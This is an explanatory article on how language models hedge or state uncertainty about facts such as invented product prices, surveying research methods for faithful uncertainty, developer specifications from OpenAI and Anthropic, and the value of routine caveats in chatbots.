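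Hedging makes sense for the battery life of a phone the model knows fairly well. It makes much less sense for an unfamiliar name, because if the phone is invented, any price the model gives will be wrong. A developer might therefore let the model hedge its claims about features but have it withhold the details when it doesn't recognize the product.

A model can meet the standard of faithful uncertainty and still be wrong. If it gives the same false price every time, it should sound sure of that price. Yona and colleagues call this an "honest mistake" and say that only more knowledge can fix it.

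Suppose a model is asked ten times for the price of an invented product, the Lego Brickharp, and gives ten different prices. "I'm not sure, but it may cost €80" would then faithfully express its uncertainty about the price. But all ten answers assume that the Brickharp exists, and the hedge applies only to the price. To catch this, a tester would have to score the implied existence claim separately. Comparing the answers with the model's replies to "Is there a Lego Brickharp?" might help, since many models reject invented names when asked directly.

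Yona and colleagues point out that a model needs to identify what it is unsure about. They contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". Some training data makes this harder by putting all doubt on one scale. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a model write the same answer at several levels of confidence, with refusal as the lowest. On such a scale, doubt about a phone's price and doubt about whether the phone exists would appear to differ only in degree.

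### Training models to hedge faithfully

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (Eikema et al., 2025) fine-tunes a model on its own answers, with hedges added. The method samples several answers to each question, measures how well they agree, and adds a hedge such as "possibly" or "likely" to match the level of agreement. This substantially narrowed the gap between how confident the model's wording was and how consistent its answers were, without reducing accuracy, and it needed no answer key. However, if a model consistently invents the same product, this method would teach it to describe that product confidently.

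*MetaFaith* (2025) changes only the prompt, using instructions based on how people reflect on their own knowledge. It improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its answers to the originals 83% of the time. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty helped only slightly.

A third approach changes the model's activations while it writes. Ji and colleagues (2025) found a direction in activation space that controls how uncertain the wording sounds. Adjusting the activations along this direction to match the model's actual uncertainty cut confident errors in short answers by about 30%.

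In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' usual answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. When the explanations were reworded to reflect the model's confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right.

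None of these results shows how the methods would work on products. Yona and colleagues also describe several difficulties with training. Fixed examples go out of date as the model learns, so a hedge that was appropriate at the start can become wrong later. Further training also tends to make models overconfident, which can weaken the signal that hedges should reflect. And a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. It would then sound doubtful about every small company, including those it knows well.

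### What developers ask their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, now has honesty and transparency as one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. An August update had already clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A question about the price of an invented phone has such a premise, because it assumes the phone exists. The same update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

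The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a hedged guess about an unfamiliar phone is a worse choice than no answer, because the guess will nearly always be wrong. A hedged answer about a familiar phone may well be worth giving.

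An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec made expressing uncertainty a guideline, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that guidelines are weak defaults that the context of a conversation can override. The October 2026 revision dropped most of the detailed style rules. The Spec describes intended behaviour, but OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

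In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution. Under both the constitution and the Spec, a plain "I don't know of it" seems a better answer about the Tavrin 7 than a confident price. Anthropic's system prompt gives Claude more specific instructions about unfamiliar names and events after its training cutoff.

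### Are routine caveats worth having?

A caveat that a model adds to every answer, such as "I may be wrong, so please check this", doesn't help the reader choose which answers to check. If a shop chatbot gets 95 of 100 answers right and adds the same caveat to all 100, a customer who follows it has to check every answer to find the five wrong ones. Most people would probably stop checking.

Routine caveats can also make a chatbot seem incompetent. Yona and colleagues argue that a model can limit its doubt to one date or one line of code, in reply to the objection that users prefer decisive answers, especially when writing or coding quickly. A chatbot could similarly state a phone's screen size plainly and say it isn't sure about the battery. Developers may also be tempted to add a caveat instead of fixing a known problem.

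The argument for routine caveats is that models can't detect all of their errors. If a model consistently gives the same false price, a caveat triggered by uncertainty won't appear, so a general warning may be the only one the customer gets. A general warning could also help people who don't know that chatbots invent things, though they may need to read it only once.

A company can put that general warning beside the chat window, where it doesn't interrupt the answers, and reserve hedges within answers for specific doubts. The warning could include something the customer can act on, such as "Please check prices on the product page before you order".
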